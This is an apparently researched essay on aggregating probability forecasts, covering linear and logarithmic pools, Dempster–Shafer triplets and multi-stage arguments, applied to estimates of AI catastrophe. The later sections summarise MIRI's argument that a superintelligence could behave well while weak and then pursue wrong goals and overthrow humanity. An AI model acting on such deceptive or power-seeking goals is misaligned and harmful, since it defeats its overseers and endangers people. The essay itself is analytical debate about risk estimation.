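| Linear pool of the risks | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
| Logarithmic pool of the risks | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Average of the two lifetimes | 0.198% (implied) | 505 years |

Ord rounded the middle figure to 100 years. He thought it better than 19.8 years but preferred 505, the average of 10 and 1,000. Linear pooling fails here only because it averages the wrong quantity. Averaging the lifetimes is also linear, and the law of total probability supports it if exactly one expert is right.

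No single annual rate can represent the two experts' views because each year of survival is evidence for the lower rate, as with the annual risks averaged earlier. A commenter explained the example this way, and Sevilla agreed. If the two views start out equally likely, the annual risk is 5.05% in the first year, about 2.7% after ten years without a failure, and about 0.15% after fifty. The table shows the chance that the institution is still standing.

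| After | One of the two experts is right | Constant 5.05% a year | Constant 1.04% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 years | 66.9% | 59.6% | 90.0% |
| 50 years | 47.8% | 7.5% | 59% |
| 500 years | 30.3% | Almost zero | 0.5% |

The linear pool gives exactly the right risk for the first year but far overstates it later. The logarithmic pool understates the risk for decades and then overstates it. The 505-year average can also mislead, because the institution has about a 50% chance of failing within 33 years, and the constant risk that corresponds to that average understates the first-year risk by a factor of 25.

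Sevilla's *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* acknowledges that no current method gives consistent answers when people convert probabilities to annual rates. Logarithmically pooling these two experts' annual risks implies a 10% chance of failure within ten years, while pooling their ten-year risks the same way gives 12%. Linear pooling has the same inconsistency.

Survival is also informative when humanity might face the same danger more than once. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord notes that many existential risks are mainly matters of ignorance rather than chance, and that this sometimes makes no difference to a one-off decision. Suppose a danger has a 10% probability of destroying humanity. If the outcome is a matter of chance each time, the probability of surviving twice is 81%. If instead the danger has a 10% probability of being always fatal and a 90%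 probability of being harmless, surviving once shows that it is harmless, so the probability of surviving twice is 90%.

### One estimate for every decision

Sevilla disagreed that the pool should depend on its use. An ideal reader would treat the forecasts as evidence and work out the probability of the event $E$ given what the forecasters said:

$$P(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_n) \propto P(E)\,P(p_1, \dots, p_n \mid E)$$

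Nobody knows the last term exactly, so people need a rule of thumb such as a pool. But the rule approximates this one probability, and no term in the formula involves a decision. Sevilla argued that if caution is a good reason to use a higher number for one decision, it is a reason to use the higher number for all of them.

Ord thinks the ideal method would use the whole spread of estimates, rather than a single pooled number, to calculate what each option is worth. Sevilla thought the spread was useful mainly for judging how much new information might change the estimate, and so whether to look for more before acting. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* therefore recommends reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and the number of forecasts alongside the pooled estimate.

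Ord's example is compatible with Sevilla's position. It shows that one annual rate can't give the probability of both "the institution fails next year" and "the institution lasts fifty years". These are different events, and each has its own probability, whatever anyone plans to do with it. By Sevilla's argument, if someone believes the logarithmic pool of 1% in the gamble, a large prize doesn't justify acting on the linear pool of 5%, because the size of the prize affects the gamble's value but not the chance of winning.

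### The humble cosmologist

Linear pooling has its own problem when the stakes are large and the chances very small, because even a small weight on a dangerous scenario keeps the average up (the floor described earlier). The pseudonymous writer titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that whoever runs it will shut it down. The cosmologist first says "I don't know", but when pressed for numbers he says the probability is somewhere between $10^{-100}$ and 1, and gives each of the 100 orders of magnitude a 1% chance. The journalist averages these and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

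The arithmetic is correct. If the logarithm of a probability is equally likely to be anywhere between $\ln a$ and 0, the average probability is

$$\frac{1-a}{\ln(1/a)}$$

which is 0.43% when $a$ is $10^{-100}$. About nine tenths of that comes from the top slice, where the risk is between 10% and 100% and averages 39%. The median of the cosmologist's distribution is $10^{-50}$, and the logarithmic pool is almost exactly the same.

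In the example, an inventor has built a device that would make any simulators want to protect us, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Using it lowers the total risk from 1 in 230 to 1 in 1,000, so a cosmologist who acts on the average should switch it on. titotal would refuse, and thinks that averaging favours speculative dangers that nobody can disprove. The estimated risk of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is roughly one in a million per century. The cosmologist's figure for simulation shutdown is thousands of times higher, even though there is good evidence about asteroids and none about simulators.

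Several commenters blamed the starting distribution rather than the averaging. Will Howard pointed out that spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude is a specific choice, and that the average depends heavily on where the range begins. A lower limit of $10^{-10}$ gives an average of 4.3%, and a limit of $10^{-1000}$ gives 0.043%. Vasco Grilo noted that the average goes to zero as the limit does, so a cosmologist who set the limit lower out of humility would report a smaller risk. The Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent ignorance about a probability, gives an average of 50%, which is no more believable. Howard thought the real difficulty was turning a clever argument into a number, which no neutral distribution can do.

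If the cosmologist's numbers are *annual* risks, he has also ignored some evidence. Grilo objected that the universe would hardly have lasted 13.8 billion years with a shutdown risk of 0.43% a year. Updating on that survival, as in the institution example, lowers the average to about 1 in 3 trillion a year. This answer is incomplete, because nobody would be around to notice if the universe had ended.

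Another commenter, harfe, sided with the journalist and suspected that the cosmologist did not believe his own numbers, especially the 1% chance of a risk above 10%. The device is a good test of this, because if he cut the weight on the top slice from 1% to 0.1%, the average would fall to about 1 in 1,200 and the device would no longer be worth using. If he is very reluctant to press the button, the weight may therefore have been too high. His reluctance doesn't justify switching to the median or the logarithmic pool, under which he would reject a device with even a 1 in $10^{49}$ chance of destroying the universe, despite a 1% chance that we live in a very dangerous one.

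Another problem with medians of probabilities, also raised by harfe, is that they depend on how someone describes their beliefs. One person might put catastrophe at 10%, and another might say there is a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 90% chance that it is impossible. Both are 10% confident that catastrophe will happen, but the medians are 10% and 0%.

A better newspaper story would have kept the breakdown. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested reporting that an expert sees a 1% chance that we live in a high-risk world. Readers would then want research into whether we do, before anyone builds a device. The breakdown is also useful in titotal's own AI example, where someone gives 5% to a model of AI in which catastrophe is almost certain, 70% to one with a 1% risk, and 25% to one with almost none. The linear pool is 5.7%, of which 5 percentage points come from the first model. News of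 weak safeguards that doubled the risk in the second model would raise the total only to 6.4%. Research that halved the weight on the first model would cut it to just over 3%.

### Confidence triplets

titotal had no solution but mentioned Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of representing evidence that doesn't force ignorance into a probability. Lohn applies it to AI risk in a brief that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in May 2026. Each expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe ($C$), certainty of no catastrophe ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is then $C$, and Plausibility is $C + I$.

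Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The triplet for rolling a star is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6), so Belief is 17% and Plausibility is 67%. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with $C/(C+N)$, which gives 33%, the share of stars among the sides already seen.

The same probability can come from very different triplets. An expert who says 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), with no ignorance, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), with almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Even the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25% could share the same Belief, 0.05%, if they differed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they did not know. To find out, Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

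To combine two independent experts, Lohn multiplies their triplets term by term. Certainty from one expert counts in full against ignorance from the other, so before any adjustment

$$C = C_1C_2 + C_1I_2 + I_1C_2, \qquad I = I_1I_2$$

and $N$ follows the same pattern as $C$. What remains is the conflict, $C_1N_2 + N_1C_2$. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest to add up to 1, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. The table combines experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, with triplets in the order $C$, $N$, $I$.

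| The rest of each expert's estimate | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is all ignorance | (0.32, 0, 0.68) | (0.32, 0, 0.68) |
| Is all certainty of no catastrophe | (0.042, 0.958, 0) | (0.03, 0.68, 0.29) |
| Is certainty of no catastrophe, but the experts are only 30% reliable | (0.078, 0.419, 0.503) | (0.076, 0.408, 0.516) |

Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, even though the experts' stated figures stay the same. In the second row, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as starting from a 50% prior and adding up independent evidence, so the usual problem of choosing a prior returns when the triplets leave out ignorance.

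For experts who have looked at the same evidence, Lohn recommends pooling the triplets logarithmically, by taking the geometric mean of each number and rescaling. But the resulting ratio of $C$ to $N$ is always the geometric mean of the experts' odds, so the implied probability is the same as if their single probabilities had been pooled logarithmically, however ignorant each expert is. For example, if one expert's triplet is (0.002, 0.002, 0.996), which implies 50%, and a better-informed expert's is (0.009, 0.891, 0.1), which implies 1%, logarithmic pooling gives 9.1%, as if both were equally well informed. Dempster's rule gives 1.0%, because it gives little weight to the expert who admits to knowing almost nothing. That is an advantage of Dempster's rule over pooling single probabilities, but only for experts whose evidence is independent.

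Triplets also let the cosmologist say "I don't know" without producing a headline, because his triplet would be (0, 0, 1) and the formula for a probability would give 0/0, which is undefined. But he still couldn't decide from the triplet whether to use the device. Belief in shutdown is zero, which counts against using it, and Plausibility is 100%, which counts in favour. He would need a rule for choosing between them, and acting on Plausibility would give even more weight than the average did to dangers that nobody can disprove. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate stronger policy.

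Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give paradoxical results and that experts have had more practice at estimating probabilities than at estimating Belief. Lohn's stated aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to add the two questions about evidence. The answers would help readers tell a well-supported 25% from a guess and decide how much weight to give each before averaging.

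## Whether averaging rules out near-certain catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. One objection is that a linear average of catastrophe probabilities across scenarios can't be close to 100% if a benign scenario has much weight. The objection is sound if the benign scenario deserves that weight, but much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

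### What the claim is conditional on

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the probability of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. It also argues that a worldwide halt to development could prevent the catastrophe. MIRI researcher Max Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would say about 99% if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but adds that Yudkowsky doesn't endorse any such number.

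Yudkowsky objects to exchanging single "p(doom)" estimates. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons, including that the probability should be conditional on what people do and that people with the same number may have wildly different models. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Someone can be nearly certain that superintelligence would cause catastrophe if anyone built it and still have a moderate overall estimate. If they give catastrophe a 99% probability in that case, a 60% chance that anyone builds it, and almost no risk otherwise, their overall estimate is about 59%. The possibility that a treaty stops development lowers the overall estimate but is not evidence against the book's claim.

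To test that claim, we also have to condition the scenario weights on someone building superintelligence, which can change them. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, and people build superintelligence 90% of the time if it is easy but only 60% of the time if it is hard, because warning signs sometimes lead to a ban. If someone does build it, the chance that alignment is easy rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or 39%.

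### When an argument may be flawed

The moderates' argument against near-certainty has four steps:

1. Even if someone builds superintelligence, at least one benign scenario deserves substantial weight.
2. Catastrophe is unlikely in that scenario.
3. The overall probability is the linear average across scenarios.
4. The overall probability is therefore well below 100%.

The averaging step follows from the law of total probability. The dispute is about how much weight to give the benign scenario and how safe that scenario is.

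Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a general version of this argument in *Probing the Improbable*. It also underlies Ord's complaint about scientists who report a model's output as their probability. The overall risk is a linear average of the risk if an expert's argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed. In their example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if so, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

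Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

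Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely *high* estimates. How far it lowers them depends on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. The table shows the overall probability of catastrophe for someone whose argument, if sound, implies 99.9%.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1% chance of a flaw | 10% chance of a flaw | 30% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
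| 5% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 94.9% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

A flaw rate of 1%, the upper estimate for retractions, barely lowers a near-certain probability of catastrophe. The moderates' position requires a higher flaw rate than that, and also a fairly low probability of catastrophe if the argument fails.

There is good reason for more doubt. Ord and colleagues separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and multiply the chances that each is adequate. The argument for near-certain catastrophe involves little calculation, but it relies on theories about a kind of system that nobody has observed. Someone who gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance if the theory is adequate, and the calculations a 99% chance should give the whole argument about an 85% chance.

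Several independent arguments for the same conclusion would reduce this doubt. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both are flawed 1% of the time. MIRI describes many pathways to catastrophe, but most assume that a superintelligence would persistently pursue long-term goals and that its developers would fail to give it the right ones. If half of each argument's 10% chance of being flawed comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are flawed is about 5.3%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't bring the chance that all of them are flawed below 5%.

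### Whether being wrong would make things safer

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, argues that uncertainty about AI isn't automatically a reason for optimism. He contrasts aviation, where success is the default and an accident usually takes several independent failures, with writing a new computer program, where failure is the default because fixing one bug leaves others that can each crash it. If building a safe superintelligence is like writing a new program, a researcher who misunderstands the system is even less likely to get it right, just as a security engineer's incomplete understanding of software is no reason to think the software is secure.

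Yudkowsky has made a similar point about rockets. If an engineer's model predicts that a rocket will fail and the model is wrong, it is unlikely to be wrong in a way that means the rocket will work. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who reviewed the book, replied that this depends on the kind of model. Someone with a general argument that humans could never invent space flight should have worried much more that the argument was wrong than about whether humans would manage it anyway.

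These replies are about different mistakes. If alignment is as hard as rocket engineering, surprises about the details will mostly be bad. But alignment may not be that kind of problem, and correcting the mistake of thinking it is would make catastrophe less likely. Langosco's argument applies mostly to surprises within the grim scenario, so it supports a high probability of catastrophe there. It gives little reason to think catastrophe is likely in the benign scenario, where ordinary training works well enough.

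MIRI makes a related argument using a lottery analogy. Someone who doesn't know which ticket will win shouldn't conclude that their own has a 50% chance. Likewise, most goals that a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing its goals is no reason for optimism. This is right if training picks a goal more or less at random. If one goal in a thousand is safe, a random draw leads to disaster 99.9% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that training reliably produces a safe goal, and the draw is random otherwise, the risk is 69.9%, and it can't exceed 70% however many bad goals exist. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the lottery analogy because developers train AIs specifically to be helpful and friendly.

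Langosco accepts that uncertainty about a model should usually lower a 99% estimate. He illustrates this with reasoning similar to his own, though the numbers aren't his. In his example, almost every concrete future that someone imagines ends in extinction, so their estimate within the model is 99%. Most ways the model could be wrong would make things worse, but several kinds of good surprise are possible, such as regulation that delays advanced AI by about ten years, or unexpected progress in understanding how AI systems work. Their combined probability is about 10%, which lowers the overall estimate to 90%.

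That is a linear average over scenarios. If good surprises prevent catastrophe entirely, giving them a weight of about 9% lowers the estimate from 99% to 90%. If they only halve the risk to about 50%, the same drop requires a weight of about 18%. Langosco's defence of high estimates therefore ends up close to the 90.4% in the running example. A person can thus accept the moderates' averaging and still think catastrophe very likely.

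He also points out that uncertainty alone doesn't explain why an estimate should stop at 80% instead of 1% or 0.1%. Someone who started at 0.01% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4,300 to reach 30%, but then only 21 to reach 90%. By this measure, a moderate at 30% has already accepted most of the case. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls 90% overconfident without saying why, but a moderate can give a reason by describing a benign scenario and explaining why it deserves a probability of, say, 70%.

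### How small the weight can be

The other way to defend near-certainty is to give benign scenarios almost no weight. An overall estimate above 99% requires their total weight to be below about 1%, unless catastrophe is fairly likely even in those scenarios.

MIRI gives several reasons for a very low weight. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, which doesn't reliably determine the goals behind that behaviour. An AI that is too weak to take over may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it is strong enough. And if the first superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody will get to try again. Harms adds that MIRI's pessimism comes from years of searching for solutions without finding any.

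A failed search is evidence that no solution exists, and it is stronger evidence the more likely the search was to succeed if there was one. Suppose someone initially gives even odds that methods like today's can produce a safe superintelligence. If those methods can't, the search is certain to fail.

| Chance the search fails even though the methods can work | Remaining chance that they can work |
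|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |

This evidence alone can lower the probability to 1% only if the searchers would almost certainly have found any solution that existed. That is hard to believe if the benign scenario is one where ordinary training is enough, because people looking for a deeper theoretical solution could fail for decades in that world too.

A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Each leaves room for a benign scenario. Harms partly concedes the point, since he thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake. He attributes their confidence to experience that readers don't share. That may explain their confidence, but it gives readers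 without the experience little reason to set the weight below 1%.

### Doubt that is already in the number

Langosco suspects that people who state high probabilities have already allowed for errors in their models. In a discussion of near-certainty, one commenter whose own estimate was a "fuzzy" 90% or more thought about 10% was the right allowance for such errors. If MIRI's "upward of 90%" already includes such an allowance, a critic who averages it with a benign scenario counts the same doubt twice.

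Asking a forecaster for their estimate on the assumption that their model is right can show whether they have already allowed for it being wrong. If they answer 99% and their stated estimate is 90%, they have. If the two numbers are the same, they either forgot to make an allowance or think that an error in the model wouldn't make catastrophe less likely.

This reply works well for an estimate of 90% but less well for 99%. Someone who says 99% after allowing for error has at most one percentage point left for all benign possibilities combined. The moderates can still object that one point is too little, even though that person has already averaged. If Harms's guess about Yudkowsky is right, the estimate is this high partly because it excludes futures with an alignment breakthrough, which other people would count as benign.

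### Five chances to escape

Bentham's Bulldog estimates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 2.6%. He reaches this figure by listing five things that could prevent the catastrophe and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 2.6\%$$

The table turns the same numbers into a list of mutually exclusive outcomes.

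| What prevents catastrophe | Chance if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 63% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 18.9% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 4.9% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| Nothing | | 2.6% |

Multiplying the steps is therefore equivalent to averaging linearly over six scenarios, with a risk of zero in five of them and 100% in the last. The moderates' argument requires only one benign scenario and may lower an estimate only to 90%. A chain of steps can lower it much further, because each chance of escape removes a share of the remaining futures. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, if five steps each have a 90% chance of going wrong, they all go wrong only 59% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, they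 all go wrong 33% of the time.

The table also shows that he disagrees most with MIRI about ordinary training, which accounts for 63 of the 97 percentage points of safety. If ordinary training had no chance of working and the other numbers stayed the same, the risk would be 8.6%. If better alignment methods had no chance either, the risk would be 29%.

The 2.6% covers only part of what this report counts as catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%, so his total is around 10%. Harms considers these other routes relevant to the book's claim, because people could die after someone builds superintelligence even if the AI didn't choose to kill them.

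### Why correlation between the steps matters

Yudkowsky calls one common misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". Harms summarises it as three mistakes: failing to update enough after each step goes wrong, overlooking other routes to the same outcome, and giving every step a middling probability. With enough steps, these mistakes can make almost anything look unlikely.

The need to update comes from correlation. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the world is grim, in which case each of five safeguards fails with a probability of 99%. Otherwise each fails with a probability of 23%. Within each kind of world the failures are independent. Looked at alone, every safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, and multiplying five of those gives 33%. But the chance that all five fail is

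$$0.75 \times 0.99^5 + 0.25 \times 0.23^5 \approx 71\%$$

The first failure is evidence that the world is grim, so the second safeguard's chance of failing rises from 80% to about 94%, and the third's to about 98% if the second also fails. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct probability that all the safeguards fail, while using 80% at every step ignores the evidence from earlier failures.

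Bentham's Bulldog replied that he had explicitly made each probability conditional on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. So he doesn't formally assume independence, but it is doubtful that his numbers are as conditional as he intends. Harms points out that one of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about better alignment methods is that reinforcement learning can direct an AI's drives. By that step, ordinary training, which relies on reinforcement learning, has already failed, so citing reinforcement learning again counts the same evidence twice.

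Harms would combine the two alignment steps into one. This leaves the result unchanged if the combined step gets a 91% chance of success, as the separate 70% figures imply. But 91% is harder to accept when stated outright. Harms is also sceptical of the 60% for near misses, because someone would have to notice the danger, organise a response, defeat the AI and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently.

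Dividing up the problem differently can produce a high probability of catastrophe just as easily. Harms imagines someone estimating the chance that humanity survives superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and answering 99% every time, because that sounds modest. Together, those answers imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. He recommends estimating only two steps, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things go well if they do.

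A breakdown into steps may give a low figure because the method is biased or because the catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, is uneasy about people who correct for the bias without considering the other explanation. One way to take both seriously is to treat them as scenarios and average their risks, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is about right, and a 10% chance that the risk is instead 90%, should put the overall risk at 11.3%.

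Averaging therefore constrains Bentham's Bulldog at least as much as it does MIRI. Someone with an estimate of 90% can still give a 10% weight to a very safe scenario, but an estimate of 2.6% rules out giving even a 3% weight to a scenario in which catastrophe is certain. He recognises the problem and gives an example in which someone whose estimate is 1% comes to think that 1% has a 90% chance of being right, 30% a 2% chance, and zero an 8% chance. Their estimate rises to 1.5%, even though they consider zero four times as likely to be right as 30%.

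### Doubting oneself and deferring to others

That example treats different people's estimates as if they were scenarios. Bentham's Bulldog also argues from disagreement more directly. He lists people he respects whose estimates are far from near-certainty, including Toby Ord at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about a third. He thinks it is unreasonable to be nearly certain when such people disagree, and admits that such disagreement also counts against his own low estimate.

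The law of total probability requires a person to average over the scenarios they consider possible, using their own weights, but it doesn't require them to give Shulman's estimate any particular weight. Another person's estimate is evidence about the world, and how much someone should change their own estimate in response depends on what they think that person knows.

Yudkowsky says that even in a world that really was doomed, there would always be a chorus of people denying it, which is a reason to change one's estimate very little when others disagree. If informed disagreement is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, it shouldn't change a 99% estimate at all. If it is three times as likely when catastrophe is *not* coming, the estimate falls only to 97%. By contrast, an equal-weight linear pool of 99% and Shulman's 20% is 59.5%, and the logarithmic pool is 83%.

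However, this calculation assumes that the 99% was justified. If able people have studied the same arguments for years and remain unconvinced, the arguments are more likely to be flawed, so the disagreement is also a reason to doubt the original 99%. Someone can account for this by giving more weight to scenarios in which their own argument fails, then averaging over the scenarios as usual. Averaging the result with Shulman's estimate would count some of the disagreement twice.

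### Whether logarithmic pooling could defend near-certainty

Logarithmic pooling cannot justify near-certainty of catastrophe when the scenarios are mutually exclusive. The pooled probability can stay close to 100% even when a benign scenario has substantial weight, but that result contradicts the person's own inputs.

Yudkowsky's best-known use of log-odds isn't an example of this defence, because it doesn't involve averaging anyone's estimates. In "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post, he proposed measuring progress by how much it changes humanity's log-odds of survival. This lets people with very different estimates agree on how useful a piece of research is. A commenter imagined an alignment breakthrough that lowers one person's risk estimate from 20% to 10% and another's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two are similar in log-odds, at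 0.81 and 0.70. Yudkowsky later said that the post was about changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute probability.

Logarithmic pooling has better support as a way of combining people's opinions, partly because it is externally Bayesian. But it would do little to bring a mixed panel's pooled probability close to certainty. For example, pooling the estimates of Ord, Shulman, Lifland and Bentham's Bulldog (2.6%) with a fifth person's 99%, all equally weighted, gives 33% with linear pooling and 34% with logarithmic pooling. This is only an illustration, since the estimates don't all cover the same outcomes or depend on the same conditions.

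If the fifth person said 99.9999% instead, the linear pool would stay at about 33% while the logarithmic pool would rise to 77%. For the logarithmic pool to reach 99%, that person would have to put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 1 in 26 trillion.
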